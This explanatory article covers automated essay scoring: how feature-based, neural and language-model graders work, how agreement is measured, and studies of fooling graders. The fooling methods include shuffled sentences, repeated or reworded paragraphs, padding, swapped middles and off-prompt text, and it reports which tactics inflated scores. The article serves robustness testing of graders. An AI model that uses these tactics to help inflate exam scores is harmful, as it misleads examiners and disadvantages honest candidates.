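# Fooling automated essay scoring with shuffled or off-prompt text, and the checks that try to catch it

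## How machine graders turn an essay into a score

Automated essay scoring is software that gives an essay a mark meant to match a trained human's. It dates back to 1966, when a program called Project Essay Grade predicted human marks from word count, sentence length and punctuation (Li, Chen and colleagues, *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, 2025). Testing companies adopted it because human marking is slow and expensive. In 2012 more than 655,000 people sat the GRE, a graduate school admission test, and each wrote two essays, which left the Educational Testing Service (ETS) with over 1.3 million to mark. According to Zhang (2013), in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, ETS was by then using its own grader, e-rater, as the only marker of practice tests, as one of two contributors to the essay score in its TOEFL English test, and as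 a check on the human marker in the GRE.

Some tests now rely more heavily on the machine. In Texas's state school tests, an engine first scores every written answer in English, and at least 25 percent of answers then go to human scorers, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). The Texas Tribune described the same arrangement in September 2026.

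### Fitting a grader and judging it

A developer usually starts with a few hundred or a few thousand essays that humans have already scored, fits the grader to most of them so that its scores match the human ones as closely as possible, and tests it on the rest. Texas requires its engine to agree with human scorers as often as they agree with each other, on answers not used in the fitting.

The usual measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Taghipour and Ng (2016), in *A Neural Approach to Automated Essay Scoring*, give the calculation in three steps:

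1. Give every possible pair of marks a penalty, (i − j)² / (N − 1)², where i is the human mark, j the machine mark and N the number of marks on the scale.
2. Count how many essays received each pair of marks, and add up the penalties.
3. Work out the total penalty to expect if the two sets of marks had nothing to do with each other, given how often each marker uses each mark.

QWK is then 1 minus the first total divided by the second.

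Suppose a human and a machine grade four essays on a scale from 1 to 4. The human marks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and the machine marks are 2, 2, 3, 3. The squared differences are 1, 0, 0, 1, an average of 0.5. The chance figure comes from pairing every human mark with every machine mark, which gives sixteen squared differences that add up to 24, an average of 1.5. (The divisor (N − 1)² appears in both totals and cancels.) QWK is 1 − 0.5/1.5, or 0.67. If the machine marks were 1, 2, 3, 2 instead, the machine would match the human on three essays rather than two, but it would be off by two points on the last one. The average squared difference would rise to 1, the chance figure would be 2, and QWK would fall to 0.50. Test developers generally want a QWK of at least 0.70.

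Most published figures come from a few public collections of school essays. ASAP, from a 2012 contest sponsored by the Hewlett Foundation, has 12,978 answers to eight prompts (the questions students must answer), with average lengths from 150 to 650 words by prompt. Its two human raters agree at an average QWK of 0.754. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) counts only four of the eight sets as essays proper; the others are short responses to a source text. PERSUADE 2.0 contains persuasive essays by American students, annotated for discourse and argument according to *S-GRADES* (2026), a benchmark that pools fourteen collections of student answers. ASAP 2.0 extends the PERSUADE collection to 24,728 essays from grades 6 to 10, scored from 1 to 6, with a human-human QWK of 0.745.

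### Feature-based scorers

A feature-based scorer computes measures that its designers chose and combines them by a formula. E-rater is the best documented. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe ten features:

- **Four error rates**, for grammar, usage, mechanics and style. The program counts the errors of each type, adds one, divides by the number of words and takes the logarithm.
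- **Organization.** A separate program labels stretches of the essay as introduction, thesis, main point, support or conclusion. The feature measures how far the essay falls short of a five-paragraph pattern with three supported main points.
- **Development**, the average length of those labelled stretches.
- **Two word measures**: how uncommon the vocabulary is, and the average word length in letters.
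- **Two vocabulary-match features.** The program turns the essay into a list of word weights. Each weight is the word's count divided by the count of the essay's commonest word, times log(N/Nᵢ), where N is the number of training essays and Nᵢ the number that contain the word. It does the same for the pooled training essays at each mark, and takes the cosine (a measure of similarity between two such lists) of the essay with each pool. One feature is the mark whose pool fits best. The other is the similarity to the pool with the top mark.

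E-rater standardises each feature (subtracts its mean and divides by its standard deviation), takes a weighted average, and rescales the result so that the machine scores have the same mean and spread as a human rater's. The weights can come from a linear regression on human scores or from expert judgement. Across 64 prompts and more than 25,000 essays, organization and development had the most weight. The two vocabulary-match features, the only ones tied to the prompt, made up 15 percent of the total weight on average, and a version without them agreed with human raters about as well as the full version.

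ETS later changed the list. According to *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018), the 2016 version had twelve features. The three new ones measured overall grammaticality, how well the essay used its sources, and discourse coherence.

Researchers still build scorers of this kind. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Comparison of Encoder-Based Language Models and Feature-Based Supervised Machine Learning Approaches*, gave lengths, spelling errors, sentence and word counts, and word-frequency lists to gradient-boosted decision trees, which sum the outputs of many small trees instead of using a single linear formula.

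### Neural scorers

A neural scorer has no hand-designed features. Its network learns its own measures from the marked essays.

Taghipour and Ng built one of the first. Each word of the essay becomes a vector of 50 numbers. A recurrent network (in their best single model an LSTM, a type designed to retain information over long sequences) then goes through the words in order. At each word it computes a new state of 300 numbers from the current word and the previous state. The next layer averages the states:

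mean state = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_M) / M

where M is the number of words and h_t the state after word t. A final layer multiplies the mean state by a set of learned weights, adds a constant and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, which the program converts back to the scale of the prompt. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the squared difference from the human marks. This scorer reached a QWK of 0.746 on ASAP. When Taghipour and Ng dropped the averaging and used only the last state, QWK fell to 0.540.

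Fine-tuned encoders such as BERT and DeBERTa have since replaced recurrent networks in most of this work. Developers first train these networks on large amounts of ordinary text, often by having them predict hidden words. The encoder splits the essay into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token and its position as a vector. Its layers then repeatedly update each token's vector with information from the others. To make a grader, the developer replaces the layer that predicts words with a scoring head. A regression head outputs one number, and training reduces its squared error, as in the recurrent network. A classification head has one output for each possible mark, and the grader assigns the mark with the highest output. *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (Ormerod and Kehat, 2025) used classification heads on ASAP 2.0. DeBERTa's agreement with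 the human scores was 0.790, higher than the agreement between the human raters.

DeBERTa accepts only 512 tokens, so it scored the longer essays without their endings. Ormerod and Kehat object that a grader can hardly be modelling organization if part of the essay is missing. But Longformer, an encoder with room for about 4,000 tokens, reached 0.798, which is only 0.008 higher than DeBERTa.

### Generative-model scorers

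In a generative-model scorer, a large language model receives the rubric and marks the essay, often without any training on marked essays. Rangel and Davalos (2026) used a typical set-up in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*. They instructed the model to act as an expert essay rater and use only the rubric, then gave it the official rubric and the essay. The model had to return a whole number from 1 to 6 with a one-sentence reason. Other designs have the model pick out the parts of the essay that the rubric mentions before scoring, add marked examples to the instruction, or let several copies of a model confer.

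Agreement with human raters varies widely. Li and colleagues found QWK values from 0.00 to 0.97, many of them below 0.70, across 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. Most of those studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which are now old. Rangel and Davalos tested 22 newer models on ASAP 2.0. The 18 open-weight models (those anyone can download) ranged from 0.268 to 0.604 on 1,000 essays. Two proprietary models came close to human agreement, Claude Fable 5.1 at 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.734. However, they were tested on only 50 essays, and the 95 percent interval for Fable 5.1 runs from 0.59 to 0.85. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) used graded examples and several cooperating agents to exceed human-human agreement on two ASAP prompts without fine-tuning.

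| Scorer | Kind | Essays | QWK with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASE, best version (Taghipour and Ng) | feature-based | ASAP | 0.705 |
| LSTM with averaging (Taghipour and Ng) | neural | ASAP | 0.746 |
| DeBERTa (Ormerod and Kehat) | neural | ASAP 2.0 | 0.790 |
| GLM-5.2, best open-weight model (Rangel and Davalos) | generative | ASAP 2.0, sample of 1,000 | 0.604 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Rangel and Davalos) | generative | ASAP 2.0, sample of 50 | 0.748 |
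| Essay length alone, scaled on 100 marked essays (Rangel and Davalos) | one feature | ASAP 2.0, same sample of 1,000 | 0.688 |

Much of the generative models' shortfall comes from how they use the scale. In tests by Rangel and Davalos, 97 percent of the open-weight models' marks were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85 percent of the human marks, and the models gave essays that humans had marked 6 an average of 4.00. After Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-marked essays to map a combination of model marks and essay length onto the human scale, QWK rose to 0.758.

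Models also differ in how harshly they grade. Sunkavalli had twelve models, mostly from 2025, grade the same 977 Brazilian exam essays. Their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points. A comparison of an essay's scores before and after tampering therefore has to use the same model version for both.

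### Why shuffled sentences can keep their score

These agreement figures all come from untampered student essays, so a grader that ignores sentence order loses QWK only to the extent that order helps predict the human mark beyond what the grader already measures. The last row of the table suggests that this loss may be small, because length alone, which is the same in any order, gets within 0.012 of the usual threshold. Attali and Burstein warned in 2006 that a grader that considers only length can agree with humans almost as well as humans agree with each other, yet is plainly not valid.

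Here is a four-sentence essay on whether towns should restrict cars:

> (1) Towns should limit car use in their centres. (2) Cars fill the air with smoke and noise. (3) For example, my own street was quiet only when the road closed. (4) Therefore the town should close more roads.

Put the sentences in the order 3, 1, 4, 2. The essay now opens with "For example" and ends on the smoke and noise.

| Measure | Original | Shuffled |
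|---|---|---|
| Words | 35 | 35 |
| Average sentence length, in words | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| Average word length, in letters | 4.37 | 4.37 |
| Error rate as in e-rater, log((0 + 1)/35) | −3.56 | −3.56 |
| Times "should" occurs | 2 | 2 |
| Content words that neighbouring sentences share | 3 | 1 |

Shuffling the sentences cannot change the first five rows. Each is a sum over sentences, g(s₁) + g(s₂) + … + g(sₙ), or is built from such sums, and a sum is the same in any order. This includes the vocabulary-match features, which start from word counts. If every feature is like this, the final score stays the same too, whatever formula combines the features, because either a linear regression or a thousand decision trees always returns the same output for the same input. Only the last row depends on which sentences are next to each other. In the original, sentences 1 and 2 share "car", and 3 and 4 share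 "road" and "close". After the shuffle, only "town" links two neighbours.

EASE, the feature-based scorer in the first row of the earlier table, placed third among 154 teams in the ASAP contest. Its features were lengths, parts of speech, word overlap with the prompt and counts of short word sequences. Shuffling whole sentences can change only the few word sequences that cross a sentence boundary.

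E-rater is less exposed to shuffling. Its grammar checks look for unlikely pairs of adjacent words, so they respond to scrambled words within a sentence but hardly at all to reordered sentences. The organization and development features can change, because the program that labels theses and conclusions was trained on annotated essays in normal order, and a displaced sentence may be labeled differently or grouped with different sentences. But the organization feature mainly checks whether the expected parts are present. The coherence feature in the 2016 version appears to depend most directly on order. It uses transition cues such as "therefore" and lexical chains, which are runs of related words through a text.

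The recurrent network does read the words in order, and each state carries over something from the words before. But shuffling an essay's sentences leaves the word order within each sentence intact. If each state depended only on the words of its own sentence, the average over all states would not change. Some information does carry over from one sentence to the next, and only that part can change. If sentences have 15 words and the influence of the previous sentence fades after three, four-fifths of the states stay the same, and averaging dilutes any change in the rest. Using only the last state would have given the end of the essay more weight, but that version scored 0.540.

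Encoders and generative models represent the position of every token, so their scores can depend on the order of the text, though they may not. Fine-tuning trains an encoder only to match marks on essays in their normal order, and Longformer's gain of 0.008 suggests that tracking the structure of a whole essay improves that match only slightly. Experiments are needed to measure how much scores change when the text is reordered.

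### Relevance, coherence and lexical cohesion

A fluent, grammatical text can still fail in three separate ways. *Relevance* is how closely the content matches the prompt. Cahill and colleagues describe *coherence* as the quality of making sense as a whole, which depends partly on arranging the parts logically and signaling how they relate. *Lexical cohesion* is how closely the words are related in meaning, whatever their order. Cohesion can also come from grammar, as when a pronoun refers back to a noun, but lexical cohesion comes only from word choice.

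A permuted essay is a real essay with its sentences or paragraphs in random order. It loses coherence but keeps its relevance and lexical cohesion, because every word is still there. A check that compares its vocabulary with the prompt, or its words with each other, will therefore pass it.

An off-prompt essay may be coherent and cohesive but answer a different question. According to Zhang, the graders of 2013 could judge relevance only at a surface level, which is consistent with the small weight of e-rater's vocabulary-match features. Newer scorers are not necessarily better at detecting these essays. The instruction in Rangel and Davalos's study and the one Ormerod and Kehat used to fine-tune a Llama model both contain the rubric and the essay but not the prompt, so the generative model has no question to compare the essay with.

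A program called BABEL generates nonsense essays by stringing rare words into grammatical sentences. These essays lack both lexical cohesion and coherence, though some of their words relate to the topic the user typed in.

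## Making the test essays and choosing a measure

To find out how a grader handles deceptive essays, a tester first has to get some. There are two main ways. People who know how the grader works can write essays meant to fool it, or a program can alter real student essays by a fixed rule, such as putting the sentences in random order. (A program can also write nonsense from scratch, as Perelman, in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, had one do.)

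How a test essay is made affects what the tester can measure. An essay written from scratch to deceive the machine has no original, so the tester can only compare the machine's score with a human's. With an altered essay, the tester can also measure how much the alteration changed the machine's score.

### Asking people to fool the grader

Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, took the first route. Yannakoudakis, Briscoe and Medlock (2011), in *A New Dataset and Method for Automatically Grading ESOL Texts*, still knew of no other published work on how easily someone who knows a grader's features can subvert it. The figures below come from Powers and colleagues' summary in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*, an ETS volume edited by Wendler and Bridgeman (2014).

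The researchers invited writing experts to trick e-rater. They gave each participant two of four GRE prompts, two of which stated an opinion to discuss and two of which presented an argument to evaluate. For each prompt, they asked for one essay that e-rater would score higher than it deserved and one that it would score lower, with an explanation of why. Participants also received a description of e-rater's general approach, its specific techniques and the cue words it searched for. The 27 people who sent in essays were undergraduates, graduate students, linguistics professors, writing assessment specialists from ETS and the coordinator of a university language centre. They wrote 63 essays, out of a possible 108 if each had written all four.

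Two trained readers then scored every essay from 1 to 6 using the normal GRE criteria and gave 0 to any essay that did not respond to the prompt. They knew the general goals of the study but not what any particular writer was trying to do. The measure was the gap between e-rater's score and the average of the two readers' scores.

| | Reader with reader | E-rater with readers |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 52% | 34% |
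| Within one point | 92% | 65% |
| Correlation | 0.82 | 0.42 and 0.37 |

The readers seem to have had no special trouble with these essays. In another study in the same volume, two human raters' scores on ordinary GRE essays correlated at 0.74 or 0.79, depending on the type of prompt, and human and e-rater scores correlated at about 0.80. On the trick essays, the humans agreed with each other as well as usual, but e-rater's scores correlated with theirs only about half as strongly as on ordinary essays. The comparison is rough because the other study used a later version of e-rater.

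Raising e-rater's score was much easier than lowering it. E-rater overrated 26 of the 30 essays that writers expected it to overrate, but underrated only 10 of the 24 they expected it to underrate, which is no better than guessing. The writers made no prediction for the other nine essays. Six of the 26 overrated essays scored only half a point above the human score, which means little when two trained readers give the same score only about half the time. The other 20 scored at least a point above it, including eight by two points or more and three by three or more.

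Two tricks produced the largest gaps. One repeated the same set of paragraphs several times. The other repeated a single paragraph with its first sentence slightly reworded, a few key words replaced and the remaining sentences reordered. A check for identical paragraphs alone would miss the second trick. Writers also succeeded with essays that used faulty logic, rambled, missed the point or jumped haphazardly between ideas, as long as they used relevant vocabulary, complex sentences or other features that raised e-rater's scores.

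The study doesn't measure how often real test takers would fool e-rater. The essay writers knew far more about e-rater than most candidates do, and 30 essays is a small sample. The study is more useful as a list of tactics to test at scale.

In response, ETS changed e-rater to flag essays with this kind of repetition and send them to human raters without a machine score. Further research led to filters for essays that share very little vocabulary with the prompt and for essays that keep repeating the same substantive words. ETS began using e-rater in live GRE scoring in 2008. Under the rules that Wendler and Bridgeman describe, only human scores count, and a second human reads the essay if e-rater's score differs too much from the first human's. A writer who pushes e-rater's score far above the human one therefore gets a second human reading but no points from the machine. ETS chose this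 arrangement because e-rater gave essays from China much higher scores than human raters did, not to stop this kind of manipulation.

### Altering real essays by rule

A program can alter thousands of essays for almost nothing, and it can change one property of the text while leaving the others alone. The drawback is that it tests only the tricks that the tester has thought of. These are the main alterations, with the choices that each one leaves open:

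- Shuffling can reorder words within a sentence, short runs of words, whole sentences or whole paragraphs.
- A prompt swap leaves the text alone and submits it to another prompt, which can be near the original in subject or distant from it.
- Replacing the middle keeps the opening and the end and fills the space between with text from another essay. The tester decides how much to keep.
- Repetition copies a sentence, a paragraph or the whole essay. The tester decides how many copies to add and where they go.
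- Padding adds new text with little or no content, such as a restatement of the question or a stock phrase.
- Word substitution replaces words with others that do not quite fit. In an example from *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020), "a happy man" becomes "a grinning man".

Shuffling sentences breaks far more of the links between neighbouring sentences than shuffling whole paragraphs does. When a program shuffles n sentences, each of the n − 1 pairs of neighbours has a 1/n chance of staying together in the right order. On average, (n − 1)/n pairs survive, which is always less than one. In an essay of 20 sentences in five paragraphs of four, a sentence shuffle leaves about one of the 19 pairs intact. A paragraph shuffle keeps the 15 pairs inside paragraphs and, on average, 0.8 of the four pairs that span a paragraph break. A grader that tracks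 only the link from each sentence to the next will therefore hardly register a paragraph shuffle, even if the argument now runs backwards. A shuffle can also leave a very short text unchanged. Three paragraphs have only six possible orders, so on average one shuffle in six returns the original, and the program should discard it and shuffle again.

The simplest way to do a prompt swap is to pick essays at random from other prompts, as *Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning* (2019) did with the ASAP collection. But essay length in ASAP varies widely by prompt, so an essay picked this way may be much longer or shorter than the essays it joins, and its score may reflect the difference in length. Matching the essays on length avoids this problem.

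Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, also controlled how similar the swapped prompts were. Their test asks students how they would handle a described situation, and each question targets one skill, such as collaboration. They re-paired answers and questions at random so that every answer appeared once and never with its own question. They did this first with questions about the same skill, then with questions about a different skill. A grader might reject the different-skill pairs because the expected content is missing. The same-skill pairs are harder to catch, because a good answer about collaboration contains much of the content expected in any answer about collaboration.

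Replacing the middle of an essay targets checks that rely on the introduction and conclusion. *Transformer-based Joint Modelling for Automatic Essay Scoring and Off-Topic Detection* (2024) kept the first and last sentences on topic and took the body from responses to a different prompt. The same study also repeated sentences, because students often do this to lengthen an answer without leaving the topic. A text with only a few repeated sentences was hard to classify as deceptive, since it was nearly the same as the honest one. The problem seems to be that the alteration was too weak, more than that detection failed, which is a good reason to test several amounts of repetition.

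The four-sentence essay on cars from the previous section can show what a grader receives after four of these alterations:

| Alteration | Result |
|---|---|
| Words shuffled within each sentence | Their should centres car limit towns in use. Noise the with cars smoke air fill and. Closed my only for street the quiet example was own when road. More should town the roads therefore close. |
| Prompt swapped | The original text, submitted to "Should bus travel be free?" (near) or "Should pupils wear uniforms?" (distant). |
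| Middle replaced | Towns should limit car use in their centres. Uniforms save families money on clothes. At my school nobody laughs at anyone's shoes. Therefore the town should close more roads. |
| Whole essay repeated | The original four sentences, followed by the same four again, 70 words in all. |

Swapping the prompt leaves the essay's text unchanged, so if a grader never receives the prompt and applies the same model to every prompt, any change in its score is noise.

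The tester also has to decide which essays to alter. *Neural Automated Essay Scoring and Coherence Modeling for Adversarially Crafted Input* (2018) used only ASAP essays above a score threshold, assuming they were coherent, and shuffled the sentences of each one ten times. The 2019 study shuffled every essay in the collection. Starting with good essays leaves room for the score to fall, which an essay with the lowest mark doesn't have. Repetition and padding are meant to raise the score, so those tests need essays that start below the top mark.

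Sampling across the whole scale covers both cases. Walsh and Ivan divided their 1-to-5 scale into ten bands and drew up to two answers from each band for each of 30 questions, 545 in all. They had found by simulation that at least 500 answers would estimate the size of an effect closely enough for their purposes. Ten shuffles of each of 50 essays are not equivalent to 500 separate essays, because shuffles of the same essay share an author, a topic and most of their features. It is safer to average the ten results and count each essay once.

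### Why altered essays need new human marks

Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, define adversarial input as any change to an essay designed to fool the grader into giving an inflated score. Whether a score is inflated depends on what it is compared with. A shuffled essay that keeps its original score has gained no points, but the score is still too high if the essay now deserves a lower one. Only a new human mark can establish what the shuffled essay deserves.

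It is tempting to skip this step and assume that every shuffled essay is bad. Consider this one:

> School uniforms have several advantages. They save families money. They make pupils easier to spot on trips. They stop arguments about clothes in the morning.

The last three sentences work in any order. So do the three middle paragraphs of a longer essay with an introduction, three independent reasons and a conclusion. Its five paragraphs have 120 possible orders, and six of them keep the introduction first and the conclusion last. A grader that gives all six the same mark has made no mistake. An essay on limiting cars may also deserve some credit under a prompt about free buses, and repetition is not always a fault. Yannakoudakis and colleagues mention British press reports that a marking system in use had given Churchill's "We Shall Fight on the Beaches" speech a low score for excessive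 repetition.

Yannakoudakis and colleagues did collect new marks. They trained their grader on 1,141 exam scripts by learners of English, using short word sequences, parts of speech, grammatical structures, length and an estimated error rate as features. They then altered six high-scoring scripts from outside that set in five ways each, and an examiner marked the 30 results. For each type of alteration, they calculated the correlation between the grader's scores and the examiner's across the altered scripts and their originals, so each correlation seems to rest on only 12 texts.

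| Alteration | Pearson correlation with the examiner |
|---|---|
| Single words shuffled within sentences | 0.960 |
| Word pairs shuffled within sentences | 0.938 |
| Word triples shuffled within sentences | 0.801 |
| Words swapped with others of the same part of speech | 0.634 |
| Sentences shuffled within the script | 0.08 |

When the sentences were out of order, the examiner gave very low marks and the machine still gave high ones. The near-zero correlation is what one would expect if the machine ignored the shuffle completely, because the examiner's marks would split into a high group and a low group while the machine's marks would be the same in both. Yannakoudakis and colleagues attribute the result to the lack of any feature for discourse cohesion. They add that a candidate has to know English quite well to write correct sentences at all.

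The high correlations at the top of the table don't show that the machine's marks were close to the examiner's, because correlation measures whether two sets of marks rise and fall together, not how far apart they are. Suppose the machine and the examiner both give all six originals 35 out of 40, but the examiner gives all six altered versions 5 and the machine gives them 25. The correlation is a perfect 1, even though the machine has overmarked every altered text by 20 points. Yannakoudakis and colleagues did find that the machine scored the scripts with swapped words higher than the examiner did.

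Only one examiner marked the texts, so there is also no figure for how far a second would have disagreed. All six scripts were good. The paper does not report whether the examiner knew that a program had altered the texts. The exam asks for two pieces of writing, which can be letters, reports, articles, compositions or short stories, and some of these depend on order more than a list of reasons does. If the shuffle treated both answers as one text, it may even have mixed a letter with a story. The experiment shows convincingly that this grader missed damage that an examiner punished heavily, but not how many marks a shuffled persuasive essay should lose in general.

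A better version would copy Powers and colleagues, who had two trained readers score each essay with the normal rubric, without telling them what had been done to it. The tester should also mix the altered essays with untouched ones, since a reader who has just seen ten shuffled essays will recognise the eleventh. No reader should see two versions of the same essay.

### Mean score change and Cohen's d

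The simplest measure is the mean score change. Subtract each essay's original machine score from its altered machine score, and average the differences:

mean change = [(a₁ − o₁) + (a₂ − o₂) + … + (aₙ − oₙ)] / n

Here oᵢ is the machine's score for original essay i and aᵢ is its score for the altered version. The result is in points on the grader's scale, so half a point on a 1-to-6 scale is not comparable with half a point on a 1-to-40 scale. Cohen's d adjusts for this by dividing the mean change by a standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. The paired form compares each essay with its own altered version.

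Suppose two graders score the same six essays before and after a shuffle. They give the originals identical scores.

| Essay | Original | Shuffled, grader A | Shuffled, grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

For grader A, the mean change is −0.5. The standard deviation is 0.89 for the original scores and 1.05 for the shuffled ones. The pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of their squares, which is 0.97. So d is −0.5/0.97, or −0.51.

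Some researchers instead divide by the standard deviation of the six changes (−1, 0, −1, 0, −1 and 0), which is 0.55, so d becomes −0.91. Both versions are called paired Cohen's d, so two studies can report very different values for the same result. Walsh and Ivan appear to use the pooled version. When they gave every character in an answer a 50 percent chance of a random typing error, the mean score fell from 3.11 to 1.70, with standard deviations of 1.17 and 1.01. Dividing the change by the pooled standard deviation gives −1.29, close to the −1.28 they report.

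The pooled version also depends on which essays the tester picks. A sample spread evenly over the scale, like theirs, probably has a larger standard deviation than a real group of candidates, most of whom score near the middle. A drop of half a point gives a d of −0.43 if the standard deviation is 1.17 and −0.63 if it is 0.8. It is best to report the mean change in points alongside d.

Grader B has a mean change of 0, and a d of 0 by either formula, because the losses of essays 5 and 6 cancelled out essay 1's gain from 2 to 4. If weak writers learn that shuffling helps essays like theirs, they have a reason to do it even though it hurts good essays. Averages can hide such gains whenever an alteration helps some essays and harms others, so the tester should also report the largest gain and the share of essays that gained a point or more. If a grader's scores vary between runs, as a generative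 model's can, some of these gains will be due to chance. Scoring the unaltered essays twice shows how many chance gains to expect.

Neither the mean change nor d accounts for the scores the altered essays deserve. If human marks for the six shuffled essays fell by 1.5 points on average, grader A's drop of 0.5 is a point too small and grader B's is 1.5 points too small. Without human marks, a tester can still count how often the original outscores its shuffled version, a measure called pairwise ranking accuracy, but this counts a drop of a tenth of a point the same as a drop of three points.

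## How far scores move when essays are shuffled, padded or off the prompt

Every kind of grader does badly on some of these tests, but which ones varies. Feature-based and early neural scorers gave erratic results. Fine-tuned encoders score an essay much lower when its words are scrambled, almost the same when its sentences are reordered, and higher when it is pasted in twice. In one experiment, generative models' scores changed more when sentences were reordered, but those models are now old. One recent system that uses generative models gave lower scores to repeated and off-topic answers, but the answers averaged only 54 words.

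### Feature-based and early neural scorers

Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues compared five older systems in their *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, which they released in 2020 and published in 2022:

- EASE, the feature-based scorer from the ASAP contest.
- Taghipour and Ng's recurrent network.
- SkipFlow, a recurrent network that also uses its states from different points in the essay to measure coherence.
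- A memory network, which stores sample answers for each mark and compares new answers with them.
- The BERT-based scorer from the 2019 two-stage learning study, whose designers had shuffled and off-prompt essays in mind when they built it.

One study altered 2,600 ASAP answers in fifteen ways. Eight alterations added text, such as Wikipedia sentences, song lyrics, repeated sentences or false facts. Three deleted sentences from the answer, and three changed its grammar, word choice or sentence order. The last replaced the whole answer with a BABEL essay. The other fourteen changed up to 25 percent of an answer's length, at its start, middle or end.

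Kabra and colleagues' main finding is that unrelated text amounting to as much as 25 percent of an answer did not lower scores, and on average raised them. The effect varied by system. EASE gave higher scores to about 80 percent of the altered answers, though usually only slightly higher. The memory network raised the scores of about half of the answers with added text and lowered the rest, often by a lot. The recurrent network raised the scores of only 8.6 percent of them. Kabra and colleagues count the other 91.4 percent as lowered, though some may have kept the same score. They put the average drop at 27 percent of the mark range and rate this scorer the most robust of the five.

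That rating is doubtful. The recurrent network's scores fell about as often, and nearly as far, when the alteration deleted sentences or changed the wording. Across the five systems, answers with unrelated additions also scored no worse than those with related ones, so a drop after adding text is not evidence that a scorer detected that the text was irrelevant. EASE, by contrast, raised the scores of 83 percent of the answers with broken grammar. If one scorer's marks fall after almost any change and another's rise, there may be a constant difference in how the program scored the original and altered versions. A recurrent scorer in the 2018 study of shuffled ASAP essays, covered in a later section, did fail to detect the shuffling.

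One test added text to answers, either keeping them at their original length or letting them grow. Letting them grow increased the share that gained points by 12 percent when the text was added at the start and 7 percent when it was added at the end, but made no difference when it was added in the middle. So part of the gain came from length alone. Altering more text also led to bigger score changes, but for three of the five systems it hardly affected how many answers gained points.

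Averaged over the eight prompts, the BABEL essays earned 34 percent of the mark range from SkipFlow, 45 percent from the recurrent network, 65 percent from EASE, 81 percent from the memory network and 92 percent from the BERT-based scorer. The BERT-based scorer, which gave the highest marks, was the only system whose designers had planned for deceptive essays, but nonsense was not one of the two kinds they had planned for.

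Kabra and colleagues surveyed 200 participants online to find out what marks the altered answers deserved. One group saw the original answer with its mark and then marked the altered version. The other group marked both versions.

| Alteration | Participants who gave a lower mark | Participants who gave a higher mark | Average drop in mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences shuffled | 68.6% | 14.5% | 24.2% |
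| Sentences repeated | 71.6% | 13.6% | 15.6% |
| False statements added | 79.9% | 10.6% | 23.9% |
| True but unrelated facts added | 88.6% | 8.6% | 29.2% |
| Song lyrics added | 91.8% | 3.2% | 32.8% |
| Grammar broken | 91.3% | 6.2% | 39.5% |

(The survey also covered on-topic Wikipedia sentences and random deletions, but the published figures for those two are identical, so at least one set is probably a mistake.)

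The participants lowered marks by much more than most of the machines did, but nearly a third of them did not lower the mark of a shuffled answer. That is plausible because the answers to four of the eight ASAP prompts average only about four to eight sentences. The participants also saw both versions of each answer, which probably made the differences more obvious than they would be to an examiner who saw only one.

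Kabra and colleagues then retrained the scorers on equal numbers of original and altered answers, lowering the altered answers' marks by the average penalty that human graders gave. The results improved only slightly.

### Why large changes can do nothing and small ones a lot

Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, found that a scorer that barely reacts when someone rewrites a quarter of the essay is not stable in general. They studied SkipFlow, a memory network and their own BERT-based scorer, using 100 essays for each of the eight ASAP prompts.

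Their main tool was integrated gradients, a method that divides an essay's score among its words. It starts from an empty input, in which all the numbers that represent words are zero, and moves in small steps towards the real essay. At each step it measures how much the score would change if one of those numbers changed slightly. The share of the score that belongs to input number i is

attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the path from b to x

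where x is the essay, b is the empty input and F is the scorer's output. Adding up the attributions of all the words gives the essay's score, provided that the empty input scores zero.

Singla and colleagues found that a minority of the words usually accounted for the score. They deleted words from essays, lowest attribution first, which often left ungrammatical text. The BERT scorer kept 95 percent of its original QWK with a quarter of the words deleted, and the other two scorers kept that much with even more deleted. With the memory network, deleting 40 percent of the words changed scores by less than 1 percent.

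Shuffling the sentences changed scores by 10 percent for SkipFlow, 2 percent for the memory network and 3 percent for BERT. About half of the scores that changed went up. Shuffling individual words gave similar results. The attributions hardly changed, so a word contributed about the same amount wherever it stood. Singla and colleagues conclude that the scorers work like "bag-of-words" models, which use the words of a text but not their order.

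Such a scorer can be too stable and too sensitive at once. Suppose it adds up a fixed weight for each word. A 300-word essay gets 3 points, all from 40 words, and the other 260 have a weight of zero. Shuffling the essay leaves the score at 3, and so does deleting 200 of the zero-weight words. But adding three words with a weight of 0.5 each raises the score to 4.5.

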